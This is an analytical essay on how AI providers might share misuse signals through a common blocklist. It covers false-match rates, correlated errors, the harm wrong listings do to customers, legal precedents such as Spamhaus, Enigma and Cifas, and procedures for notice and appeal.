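Logs are the main defence against misuse by a member's own staff. Blinding makes them more important, because the key holder can't see whose details a member submits. A curious employee could check whether a politician or a former partner is on the list, and the request would look like any other. Someone could also enumerate the list by testing every possible phone number or email address. Hagen and colleagues queried every American mobile number on Signal within weeks, and *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) shows that such attacks still work at the scale of three billion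 accounts.

The key holder should therefore cap each member's requests at a little above its normal number of sign-ups and count the requests it receives. The member should log which employee or system made each request and which customer account prompted it. An auditor can then compare the key holder's count with the member's log. If the key holder counted 60,000 requests in a week and the member can show accounts for only 50,000, then 10,000 checks had no customer to justify them. An employee who checks a single name would escape this comparison, so members should let only their software request hashes and require a second person to approve any manual check.

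## Deciding what a match should trigger

Suppose provider B checks its new customers against the shared list, and Anna's email address matches an entry from provider A. B knows that A banned someone who used this address. It doesn't know whether that person was Anna, or whether she has done anything wrong on B's service. Some of B's possible responses would hurt an innocent Anna far more than others.

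### Seven possible responses

From roughly the mildest to the most severe, B could do the following:

| Response | What it costs an innocent customer | Who already does something like it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Log the match | Very little, if B deletes the log on time | Mail filters that add a listing to a spam score |
| Watch the account more closely | Some privacy | Mail filters that tag a message for further checks |
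| Ask for identification | A delay, or exclusion for lack of the right document | Websites that make visitors from suspect addresses solve a puzzle, a much weaker check |
| Limit capabilities | Refusals or weaker answers | OpenAI, for requests that look like hacking |
| Warn | Worry, and a mark on the account | Safe Browsing |
| Suspend | Lost work and perhaps lost income | Mail servers that reject listed senders, and OpenAI for some business customers |
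| Report to the police | Possibly a criminal charge | None of the blocklists |

Many network operators block any address that appears on a blocklist. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues surveyed 65 operators for *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020). Of these, 85% used blocklists and 59% blocked listed addresses directly, while 35% fed the lists into a system that weighs threats. Operators seem to know that the lists can be wrong. Most of the 34 who answered questions about shared and reassigned addresses thought such addresses made the lists inaccurate.

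Safe Browsing automates a milder response, which is to show a warning. Google acknowledges that it may misidentify a safe site as dangerous, but a visitor who trusts the site can click past the warning. The warning also goes to the potential victim, whereas an AI provider's suspension would alert the suspect, who can't click past it and, if guilty, would learn that the provider has noticed.

AI providers already use most of these responses for misuse they detect themselves. OpenAI issues warnings, suspends accounts temporarily, requires some users to verify their identity or age, and closes accounts permanently. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

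Limits on capabilities are the easiest of these to impose without anyone noticing. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), OpenAI's coding tool sends suspicious requests to an older model that is less capable at hacking, and after repeated flags it can do this for all of an account's requests. The user sees a notice. Anthropic promised similar notices in June 2026 after a backlash (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Without a notice, an offender would be less sure of having been detected, but an innocent user would probably conclude that the model was bad at the task and never make the complaint that the provider needs to find its mistake.

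As a cautious middle course, B could respond to a match by asking Anna for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. If Anna passes, B knows who she is, but it still doesn't know whether she is the person A banned, unless A had also verified that person's identity.

### What share of matches would be correct?

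When misuse is rare, most matches can be wrong even if the signal sounds accurate. For example, a hypothetical provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are malicious. A signal catches 60% of the malicious accounts and wrongly matches 0.1% of the rest.

It therefore finds 6,000 malicious accounts. But it also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 99,990,000 accounts, or 99,990, so only about 6% of the matches are correct. If the provider suspended every matched account, it would suspend nearly 17 innocent customers for each offender.

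There are two obvious ways to improve on this. The provider could find a signal with a much lower error rate, or it could act only when two signals agree:

| Rule for a match | Malicious accounts matched | Innocent accounts matched | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 0.1% error rate | 6,000 | 99,990 | 6% |
| One signal, 0.001% error rate | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Two independent signals, each with a 0.1% error rate | 3,600 | 100 | 97% |
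| Two signals, but the second only repeats the first | 6,000 | 99,990 | 6% |

The third rule looks best, although it misses 2,400 malicious accounts that one signal would have caught. Its accuracy comes from multiplying the two reports' error rates (0.1% of 0.1% is one in a million), so the whole gain disappears if the second report just repeats the first.

A small amount of copying causes most of the loss in reliability. If the second provider copies the first in 1% of cases and judges the rest for itself, about 1,100 innocent accounts are flagged by both providers, and the share of matches that are correct falls from 97% to 77%. If it copies in 10% of cases, the share falls to 28%.

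The result depends just as much on how common the misuse is. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, so some kinds of abuse, perhaps bulk fake sign-ups, may be far more common than one account in 10,000. If a million of the 100 million accounts were malicious, 86% of the original signal's matches would be correct, compared with 0.6% if only 1,000 were. The same signal could therefore justify an automatic response to fake sign-ups but be nearly useless for finding people who plan violence.

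### What wrong matches have cost

On the morning of 31 January 2009, Google's search engine marked nearly every website as dangerous. Someone updating the list of harmful sites had mistakenly entered a single slash, which the software treated as matching all web addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google falls victim to human error*. Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) reports that the problem lasted from 6:30 to 7:25 a.m., while Virus Bulletin (2009) puts it at about 40 minutes. Google rolls out updates in stages, which may explain the difference.

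People who clicked on a result reached a warning page instead of the site. Dark Reading reported that millions of them followed a link on that page to StopBadware.org, an organisation that helped Google set its criteria for dangerous sites, and that the traffic knocked StopBadware's site offline.

Google's engineers found the error quickly, partly because it was obvious. An AI provider could make a similar mistake that is much harder to notice. If provider A hashes an empty phone-number field and uploads the result, the entry will match every customer, at any member, who left that field blank. The operator can't see how many customers an entry matches, so each member should set its own limit. For instance, a member might refuse to act on any entry that matches more than 20 of its accounts until someone has investigated.

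Shared and reassigned IP addresses cause smaller errors all the time. Many households or phones may share one address, and an internet provider may give a spammer's address to someone else the next day. Ramanathan and colleagues looked for both problems in 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. To find shared addresses, they contacted users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and looked for addresses from which two or more replied at the same time. To find reassigned addresses, they used logs from measuring devices in people's homes to identify areas where a device's address changed daily.

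About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address. The researchers found only two users behind 68.5% of the shared addresses, and 78 behind the most heavily shared one. They could count only people who were using BitTorrent, so the true numbers were probably higher. Reassigned addresses stayed listed for three days on average, but some stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer measurement period.

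More recent data suggests that sharing of IP addresses is now very common. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, by Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues, analyses a day of traffic from February 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites. After bots were filtered out, 5% of visitors' addresses accounted for 55% of requests. Blocking one of these addresses could affect many people.

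Cloudflare's customers seem to treat such addresses more harshly. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found that bots sent a median of 4.8% of the requests from addresses that internet providers share among many subscribers, and 4.7% of those from other addresses. Yet websites restricted the number of requests from shared addresses three times as often. Part of the reason may be that a thousand people behind one address will exceed a limit that suits a single household.

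It is less clear which countries suffer most. Giotsas and Fayed expect the burden to fall on developing regions, especially in Africa and parts of Asia, because they have many users and few addresses. Habib and colleagues, who include Fayed, found no obvious pattern that predicts where traffic concentrates on few addresses. They think the link with scarce addresses may be a misconception.

### Losing every model at once

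A shared list could make a mistaken ban more harmful by preventing the customer from switching to another AI provider. Without such a list, someone banned by mistake can normally open an account elsewhere the same day, and many businesses keep a second provider in reserve.

Safe Browsing shows how this happens without any agreement to exclude anyone. In November 2022 a friend told Stephen Brennan, who ran a small social media server for people he knew, that a browser was flagging it as deceptive. In *My experience being blocked by Google Safe Browsing*, Brennan (2022) reports that he found the same warning in Firefox on his computer and on iPhones, because the major browsers all used Google's list. He suspected the server was flagged because its login page looked like those of other servers running the same software. The warning disappeared within about six and a half hours. He thought it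 had done him little harm, but that a small online shop might have lost customers for good.

Suppose five AI providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of innocent customers. If their mistakes were independent, practically nobody would lose access to all five. But if all five automatically ban everyone on a shared list, and that list wrongly includes 0.1% of innocent customers, then those customers lose access to all five. With 100 million customers, that is about 100,000 people. Each provider's error rate is 0.1% in both cases, so a provider that looked only at its own rate wouldn't notice the difference.

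A firm could be hit harder than a person. If its product sends customers' questions to one company's model and uses another's as a backup, a match on the firm's payment card could cut off its access to both. The firm could still run an open model on its own machines, but rebuilding the product around that model might take weeks.

Mistakes can also spread from one service to another inside a single company. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google wrongly disabled a developer's whole account while he was verifying his identity for its coding tool. Google blamed its anti-hijacking system and said the error had nothing to do with AI use. When someone does misuse its AI tools, Google says it normally warns them and then disables only the tool they misused. A similar limit would be sensible for a shared service, so that a match about AI misuse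 doesn't lock anyone out of their email.

### Who is most exposed

Security researchers do much of what attackers do, such as looking for weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may affect legitimate security work, and *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* describes dozens of complaints from developers about false alarms. Researchers can apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, but another provider might not know they were approved. If provider A mistakes a researcher for an attacker and shares her details with provider B, B should first check whether it has approved her work itself, then ask whether anyone at A considered that she might be a researcher.

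People who share an internet address include students, office workers, and mobile phone users whose provider gives hundreds of them the same one. They usually can't tell they share it, and they can't choose a different one.

A reseller's customers may lose access because of someone else's activity. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation can lose access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a certain threshold. If the organisation labels each end user with a unique code, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A shared service also needs to distinguish between an organisation and its individual users. In workspaces that an organisation manages, OpenAI limits Trusted Access to approved internal users, so a reseller can't extend it to an honest security firm that is its customer.

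Identity checks also create a risk that some users will lose access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that in October 2026 several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended them after they verified their identity. Anthropic hadn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. A spokesperson quoted by Business Today (2026) said the company asks for identification in a small number of cases where it sees signs of fraud or abuse. If every match triggered an identification request, many more people would face one, including some who have no acceptable document.

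### How much to automate

Speed is the best argument for automatic action. Ramanathan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection* (2020) that software can check addresses against a blocklist as fast as traffic arrives, so a blocklist can serve as an emergency response to a new or very large attack. AI providers also need speed against distillers who replace each banned account with a new one, because a reviewer who needs a day for each case can't keep up with them.

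The other argument is scale. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months average about 63,000 a day, far too many for people to investigate at any length. A promise of human review may also mean little in practice. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to read.

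By contrast, 94% of the hypothetical signal's matches were wrong. Investigating all 105,990 matches at 15 minutes each would take about 26,500 hours, or 13 people working for a year, which is roughly four and a half hours for each malicious account found. A large provider could afford that staffing to stop ransomware or weapons development, but probably not to stop spam.

Whether automation is reasonable depends mostly on what the match identifies. If a customer asks a model to send out a link to a listed phishing page, the provider can refuse automatically, and a mistake blocks only one request. A match on Anna's email address identifies Anna herself, so a mistake could make her lose her whole account. B should treat that match only as a reason to check its own records, as Lantern's members must do.

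In urgent cases, B could impose a mild temporary limit, such as restricting Anna's account to a few hundred requests a day for 48 hours while someone investigates. Most new customers would never notice, but a distiller who needs tens of thousands of requests would have to wait. If nobody reviews the case in time, the limit should lapse, so that a backlog weakens the provider's enforcement rather than harming the customer.

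A match alone should never lead to a police report. Provider A saw the conversation and can describe it to the police. B saw only the match, so a report from B would make the accusation look stronger without adding any evidence. A report can also have serious consequences for the person. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic reported what she had told Claude about her violent ideas.

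Doing too little about a flagged account can be worse than doing too much. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed and banned it but did not alert the police. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that staff had found no credible and imminent plan for violence. The following February the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not contacting the police.

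More automation might not have changed this outcome, because the software had flagged the account and the difficult part was judging what the messages meant. OpenAI has since made more than 200 police referrals in a single quarter, but Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no baseline. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now reports people much more readily. The total also doesn't show how many reports were justified.

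### A trial that only logs matches

Members could record matches for three months before acting on any of them. This would show how useful the signals are to each member, at little risk to innocent customers. Each provider would continue its usual detection and enforcement, but the staff who ban accounts would not see the matches. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether the staff would have found an offender without help. Signals about immediate threats to life should be exempt and go straight to a reviewer.

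For each match, the provider would log the time, the type of signal, the kind of misuse, the evidence grades and the member that sent it. After the three months, reviewers would examine a random sample of the matched accounts, mixed with similar unmatched accounts, without knowing which are which. If they find misuse in a surprising number of the unmatched accounts, they may be too quick to label activity as misuse.

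The results might look like this for 1,000 reviewed matches of one type (the numbers are hypothetical):

| What the provider finds | Matches |
|---|---|
| No misuse | 400 |
| Misuse it had already caught before the match | 350 |
| Misuse it caught after the match, with a median delay of nine days | 150 |
| Misuse it never caught by itself | 100 |

Three figures matter most. *Precision* is the share of matches that are correct, here 60%. *Added detections* are offenders the provider would otherwise have missed, here 100. *Time gained* is how much sooner a match would have alerted the provider to offenders it caught later, here a median of nine days for 150 accounts. So although 60% of the matches were correct, only 25% were useful to the provider. The provider should wait another month or two before counting an offender as missed, since its own systems may be slow.

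The provider should also record how many of the people wrongly matched were security researchers, people on shared networks or customers of resellers. An outside auditor could count how many innocent people matched at several providers, because automatic bans would shut them out everywhere. The auditor could also check how often two reports about the same person were based on separate evidence.

Members should agree on thresholds before they see the results of a silent trial. They might allow temporary automatic limits for a type of signal only if at least 95% of its matches are correct, and use other types only as leads. They should measure accuracy again after they start acting on matches. Offenders have no reason to change their email addresses or cards during a silent trial, so the first results will probably be better than later ones.

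## Correcting wrong listings and answering for them

Even if 95% of a signal's matches are correct, the other 5% flag people who have done nothing wrong, and those people need a way to get the mistake fixed. This can be hard even when the listed item is only a website.

### How Google listed Immich twice

Immich is an open-source program for storing photos on one's own server. In October 2025 its developers noticed that browsers were showing Google's red warning page on every site under their domain, immich.cloud. According to *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025), nobody on the team understood how the warning worked, and they spent a few days hoping it would go away. They then found that they could request a review only through Google Search Console, a tool for website owners that requires a Google account.

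The team finally learned the reason from Search Console. Google said it had found pages that "attempt to trick users into doing something dangerous", and the addresses it listed were previews, temporary copies of Immich that the team creates to try out code changes. Rasmussen guesses that Google mistook the previews for imitations of Immich's demo site.

To request a review, the Immich team had to explain how they had resolved the problem, and Google warned that requesting one without fixing anything would lead to longer waits. The team had nothing to fix, so they wrote that the sites were their own and weren't impersonating anyone. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, but listed all of it again after the team created a new preview. Their best guess is that Google's crawler found the new address on GitHub, where Immich posts a link to each preview. They decided to move the previews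 to a separate domain, immich.build, so that another listing would do less damage. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* names Jellyfin, YunoHost and Nextcloud among other open-source projects that have had similar trouble.

This is Immich's side of the story, but a service for AI providers could easily repeat each of these mistakes:

- **No notice reached the team.** Google says it notifies the owners of compromised sites, but Immich's developers learned of the listing from the warning page and from users' complaints.
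- **The listing was too broad.** A few preview pages were enough to put a warning on the whole domain, including the team's internal tools. A shared service would do the same if it listed a company's payment card because of one employee.
- **The correction didn't last.** Google accepted that the previews were harmless, but apparently kept no record that stopped its software from making the same judgement about the next one.

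The form also gave people who had done nothing wrong no way to say so. An AI provider that asks banned customers to explain what they have changed would create the same problem for innocent customers.

### Getting off a spam blocklist

Spam blocklist operators have argued about delisting (taking an item off the list) since the early days. In their 2012 guidelines, Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to answer removal requests within two days and require an answer within seven. They also say that the conditions for removal should match the reasons for listing, and that operators must not use their own blocklist to filter the mailbox that receives removal requests, because that would block the people who need to write to it.

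Many listings should expire. Lewis and Sergeant report that on some automated lists, entries become less accurate as the last sighting of abuse gets older. A list that detects abuse quickly can use very short expiry times, because it will soon relist anyone who is still sending spam.

The same reasoning supports "no questions asked" removal, in which anyone can enter a listed address on a web page and have it removed at once, for free. The operator limits how many requests one person can make and watches for organised attempts to cheat. This policy corrects mistakes quickly and keeps small disputes from growing.

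Some operators instead demanded a fee, or a donation to charity, before removing an entry. Lewis and Sergeant write that this comes "perilously close" to extortion even if the operator is honest, and they advise mail administrators not to use such lists. Charging for removal also gives the operator a reason to list more people. A service that shares misuse signals among AI providers should charge its members, not the people it lists.

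Removing listings on request, with no questions asked, would work well for web and network addresses, which an AI provider can check again, but badly for a banned customer's email address. The provider that closed the account will see no further misuse from that customer, and any other provider would have to wait until the customer misused its own model. Someone therefore has to review the evidence before removing personal details.

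Lewis and Sergeant also describe what to do if the detection system breaks. One popular blocklist switches off the faulty part, deletes everything that part listed, including entries that may be correct, and publishes a short explanation. An AI provider that discovers a bug in its fraud classifier should do the same, rather than wait for each wrongly listed customer to complain.

### When nobody knows whose list it is

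Immich's developers knew that Google had listed them, but the source of a listing isn't always clear. In 2026, several developers complained on Apple's forums that Safari flagged their sites as fraudulent, even though Chrome opened them normally and Google's lookup tool showed no problem.

An older iMore article, *Here's Apple's statement on Safari Fraudulent Website Warning and Tencent*, says Safari used Google's list, or Tencent's on devices set to China. *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning on two of my legitimate sites* describes a developer who reported the error to both Google and Apple. The warning he saw began "Apple has identified", which suggested that Apple had its own list. A participant in *Possible increase in false positive "Fraudulent Website Warning" detections in Safari (2026)* (2026) reported finding Apple's own list of deceptive sites, stored in a different folder from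 Google's lists. A site owner who relied on the iMore article would appeal to Google, which would have nothing to correct if the site was only on Apple's list.

The owners could only guess why Apple had flagged their sites. One, whose two sites shared neither code nor hosting, suspected that Apple had linked them through his name. Two others found that all four of their domains used Aeza, a Russian hosting company under sanctions. If that was the reason, Apple may have misjudged these customers even if it was right to distrust the host. The complaints don't prove that Apple made mistakes, since a fraudster could post the same ones. But honest owners seem to have had no working way to learn the reason. The developer in *Safari "Deceptive Website" warning persists after hosting migration* (2026) requested reviews on 20 July and 11 August and received no acknowledgement of either.

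One forum user advised the owner of the two sites to give up and start again under an unrelated name. A website owner can do that, though it has drawbacks. Anna, the customer whose email address matched an entry from provider A, can't easily change her identity, although a fraudster with a supply of disposable email addresses can. If provider B turns Anna away and mentions only "a breach of our policies", she will appeal to B, which has no record of one. B has to tell her that a shared listing contributed to its decision and who made that listing.

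### What the Spamhaus lawsuit settled

Probably the best-known lawsuit against a spam blocklist took five years and ended in an award of three dollars. e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company, sued Spamhaus in 2006 for listing it as a spammer, claiming defamation and two kinds of interference with its business.

Judge Hamilton's ruling in the final appeal, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), recounts that Spamhaus, which is British, first objected that the trial court had no jurisdiction over it, then withdrew its answer and stopped defending itself. The trial court therefore ruled against it by default and awarded e360 $11,715,000, relying on a sworn statement from David Linhardt, who ran e360. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but set aside the damages and the injunction (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007).

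e360 then had to prove its losses, and did so badly. It missed deadlines, raised its claim to $135 million and named sixteen new witnesses, whom the trial court excluded. The court awarded $27,002. In 2011 the appeals court cut this to one dollar for each of the three claims, because e360 had calculated its lost revenue and not its lost profit.

The case offers blocklist operators little reassurance. No court decided whether Spamhaus was right to list e360, or whether an operator is liable for a wrong listing, because Spamhaus had already lost that part of the case by not defending it. The outcome depended on e360's weak proof of damages.

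The e360 case shows why damage from a public blocklist is hard to prove. Hamilton noted that Spamhaus blocked no email itself and gave its list away without recording who used it. Its staff were therefore unlikely to know how many of e360's messages the list's users had blocked. A service for AI providers, by contrast, would have logs showing which members matched an entry and when. A business that lost access to two models could ask a court for those logs and use them to show its losses from the listing.

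### Would American immunity cover a list of people?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. It also protects companies that provide tools for blocking material that is obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a company that made advertising software sued Kaspersky, whose security program removed that software from customers' computers. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, ruled that Kaspersky was immune from the suit. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company with such broad immunity might block content for anticompetitive purposes or "merely at its malicious whim" (quoted in Tushnet, 2019, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*).

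His worry became the central issue in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, a case between two security software companies. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users seemed to dislike, and began flagging Enigma's two most popular products. Enigma sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit revived it and held that Section 230's immunity doesn't cover blocking a competitor for anticompetitive reasons.

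Malwarebytes next argued that its labels were only opinions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority held that a product either contains malicious files or doesn't, so "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact. The dissenting judge thought that being a threat is a matter of degree, with no verifiable threshold. In June 2024 the trial court allowed claims of false advertising and interference with business to proceed. None of these rulings found that Malwarebytes had done anything wrong, but it had by then been trying to get the case dismissed for nearly eight years.

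The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes these rulings in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, where he argues that the cost of such lawsuits will make companies approve doubtful software, especially if its maker can claim to be a competitor. That seems plausible, and AI providers would face the same pressure, since some of the customers they most want to list are rival AI companies that distil their models.

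The reasoning in *Zango* fits a shared list of phishing pages quite well. A provider that uses the list to stop its model from opening those pages is blocking harmful material, much as Kaspersky did.

A list of people is a much worse fit. Section 230 protects restrictions on access to material, and Anna isn't material. Kaspersky's customers had also installed its software to protect their own computers, whereas provider B would be using the list against its own customer. The Ninth Circuit did remove a passage from its first *Enigma* opinion which said that blocking couldn't depend on who had provided the content, as Tushnet (2020), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, reports. This may help a tool that blocks everything from a known source of malware. It is harder to see how it would protect a decision about whom to serve. (A separate US statute protects some sharing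 of cyber threat data.)

The idea that a blocklist only publishes opinions also looks weaker after *Enigma*. "Anna is a fraudster" is a factual claim that may be false. "On 3 May we closed an account that used this email address, for breaking our fraud rules" is also a factual claim, but provider A can prove it, and it remains true even if a stranger was using Anna's address. It could still harm her by implying that she committed fraud, so provider A needs good evidence even if it words the listing carefully.

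### What European and British law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart apply to lists of people, including hashed lists that members can match to their customers. Cifas, a non-profit founded in 1988, has long run a list under such rules. Banks, insurers, lenders and phone companies record suspected fraud in its National Fraud Database and check new applicants against it. Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud*.

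| Duty | What the law requires | What Cifas does |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | A recognised ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the person | Relies on its members' legitimate interest in preventing fraud and publishes its reasoning |
| Notice | Say who holds the data and why, normally within a month if it came from somebody else | Members give every applicant a general notice, but need not announce a particular listing |
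| Access | Give people a copy of their data, normally within a month | Free copy, with the reason for the listing and the name of the firm that made it |
| Correction | Correct errors and tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The firm reviews the complaint first, then Cifas does |
| Automated decisions | The EU restricts serious decisions made by software alone. Britain relaxed this in 2025 but kept the right to human review | Members may automate decisions if they tell applicants |
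| Time limit | Keep data no longer than necessary | Up to six years for fraud cases, 18 months for intelligence reports and 12 months for scam signals |

To have a lawful basis, a shared service would have to weigh its purpose against the harm to the people on the list. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* argues that preventing fraud benefits the public as well as the members, because fraud raises prices for everyone and victims of identity theft want it stopped. AI providers could make a similar argument about phishing or ransomware, but would find it harder to make about distillation, where the main interest at stake is often their own business. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, so a list that accuses people of crimes may need specific authority in national law.

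Cifas also limits how members may use weaker information. It sends some of them confidential intelligence reports about possible fraud. Members may use such a report only to start their own investigation, not as the reason for refusing a customer.

Cifas sometimes answers an access request by telling the person that it holds nothing about them, but that their phone number or email address appears in somebody else's fraud case. In a service that lists only hashed email addresses, phone numbers and cards, nearly every match would be partial in this way. The operator couldn't look Anna up by name, so it would have to make her prove that her email address is hers and then ask the key holder to hash it. Without that proof, an employer or a former partner could find out whether she is on the list.

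### Complaints about Cifas

Someone on the Cifas database may be unable to open a bank account or get a mortgage. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer organisation Which?, found that people may learn of a listing only after several firms have turned them down. They can complain to the firm that listed them, then to Cifas, and, if the firm is a financial business, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts. The ombudsman can't hear complaints about Cifas itself, according to the service's *Fraud markers*, but it can order the firm to remove a listing and pay compensation.

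In 2022–23 the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas, and it was upholding about 31% of such cases. Cifas replied that the number of overturned listings was extremely low compared with the 409,000 cases its members had recorded in 2022. Neither the share of complaints upheld nor the share of listings overturned is an error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, which raises the first, and people who don't know they are listed can't complain, which lowers the second.

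The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5946650* concerns Mr G, who applied to Santander for a loan in July 2024. His application was genuine, but his details matched fraudulent applications at other firms, so Santander refused the loan and added its own listing of him for using a false identity. The ombudsman understood why Santander was suspicious but found that it should have investigated instead of relying only on what other firms had reported. In late 2025 she ordered Santander to remove the listing, which had made it harder for Mr G to remortgage, and to pay him £200. AI providers would make the same mistake if they listed customers only because another provider had.

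*DRN-6096637*, a Financial Ombudsman Service decision, concerns Mr K, a car dealer who discovered his listing when his bank told him it was closing his account. Somebody had applied for car finance in his name with altered bank statements. He said it wasn't him, but the lender had a matching driving licence and a video selfie, and the ombudsman left the listing in place. She added that if he did prove an impostor had applied, he probably couldn't complain to her service, because he would never have been the lender's customer. People who were impersonated have the strongest case, but they may therefore be unable to use the ombudsman, the main outside check. A signal-sharing service for AI providers must accept appeals from anyone whose details are on its list, including people who never had an account with the provider that listed them.

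Delay also makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. TSB listed Mr O in February 2023 after other banks reported fraud involving his account. When he complained in July 2025, he said he had lost his card and that his housemate had probably used the account, but he had no messages or other evidence to support this. In *DRN-6276164*, the Financial Ombudsman Service rejected his complaint, partly because he hadn't answered TSB's questions at the time. He may well have been guilty, but an innocent person who first heard of a listing two years later would have the same trouble finding proof.

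### A minimum appeal procedure

If Anna appeals provider A's listing of her email address, these deadlines would be demanding but realistic. Cifas resolved 87% of complaints about fraud cases within 14 days in 2016, according to its *Consumer Affairs*. In *Cifas Marker*, Revolut promises customers a decision within about five business days.

| Time since the appeal | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
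| 1 hour | Operator | Marks the entry as disputed. Members may still use it as a reason to check their own records, but not to restrict Anna's account |
| 2 days | Provider A | Gives Anna the name of the person who will decide and explains what evidence would help |
| 7 days | Reviewer at A | Decides and gives reasons. If there is no decision, the operator withdraws the entry |
| 8 days | Operator and members | If Anna wins, delete the entry, lift any restrictions it caused and confirm this to the operator |
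| 21 days | Outside reviewer | If Anna lost and appealed again, makes a final decision |

**Notice.** When A decides to list Anna, it should write to tell her which details it is sharing, which rule it believes she broke, when the entry expires and how to appeal. If A waits two weeks before sharing personal details, in case the account was hijacked, it should send the notice at the start of that period. It should use contact details from before any suspected takeover. If a stranger signed up with Anna's email address, the notice will still reach her.

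A could delay notice if giving it would endanger someone, if the police request the delay in writing, or if A is still investigating a network of accounts. A second person should approve each delay, which should lapse after 30 days unless someone renews it with fresh reasons. An auditor should compare how often each member uses these exceptions, because a member that always has an ongoing investigation is in effect refusing to give notice.

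A must name a reviewer who has the authority to reverse the listing and did not approve the original ban. A should tell Anna enough about the evidence for her to answer it, such as the dates and the kind of activity, even if it keeps its detection methods secret. The second reviewer should not work for any member. AI providers would have to appoint and fund one, since the Financial Ombudsman Service covers only financial businesses.

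The operator should keep contacting members until each one confirms that it has acted on the correction. It should also find any reports that the wrong entry prompted, as Mr G's case shows, and ask the members who made them to check whether their own evidence is enough. It should keep a protected record of the correction so that the same evidence can't put Anna back on the list, and so that a person must read the earlier decision before new evidence can. When the key holder replaces its key, the operator must carry these records over, or Anna could be listed again, as Immich was.

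Notifying users that they have been listed can help attackers. A fraudster who learns that provider A has shared his email address and card will use different ones at provider B. This makes careless offenders harder to catch, since they might otherwise have reused the same details, but it matters less with professionals, who would have changed them anyway. The ban has also already revealed that A detected something, so he learns from the notice only that other providers know.

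A can limit what an offender learns. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that blocklist operators keep a public record of why they listed each item, but allow them to leave out anything that would expose a spamtrap. Similarly, A could tell Anna that it found phishing messages in her account in early May without revealing which pattern gave them away. A wouldn't need to notify anyone about behaviour patterns, since they don't identify a person.

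The members could also measure how much early notice weakens detection. For ordinary fraud cases, they could notify a random half of newly listed customers immediately and the rest after 30 days, then compare how many from each group turn up at other providers under the same details. During those 30 days, members should use the entries only to check their own records, so that nobody loses an account because of a listing they haven't heard about. If the two groups match about equally often, early notice does little to weaken detection. If early notice sharply reduces matches, the members could justify a short delay for that kind of fraud.

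## Governing and paying for the service

Reviewers, auditors, a key holder and appeals staff cost money, and whoever pays will usually want a say in what the service lists. Since 1997, the older services have tried most of the possible funding and governance arrangements, and several have changed hands while some have closed.

### Who paid for the older services

| Service | Who pays | Who decides | What happened |
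|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing | Google, with some income from a paid version for commercial users, Web Risk | Google | Still running after more than 20 years |
| PhishTank | OpenDNS, then Cisco | Volunteers, under the company's rules | Cisco bought OpenDNS in 2015 |
| Spamhaus | Commercial and high-volume users, who buy data from Spamhaus Technology | Spamhaus | Still running after 28 years |
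| MAPS | Subscribers from 2001 | MAPS | Trend Micro bought its owner in 2005 |
| SORBS | Its founder and a university host, then two security companies | Its founder, then the companies' staff | Proofpoint closed it in 2024 |
| GIFCT's database of terrorist content | Technology companies | Members add entries, and the founding companies sit on the board | An independent non-profit took it over |

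MAPS, the organisation behind the first blocklist, gave its data away until 2001, when it began charging for access. By then, several companies it had listed had sued it. Its lists ended up with Trend Micro, a security company.

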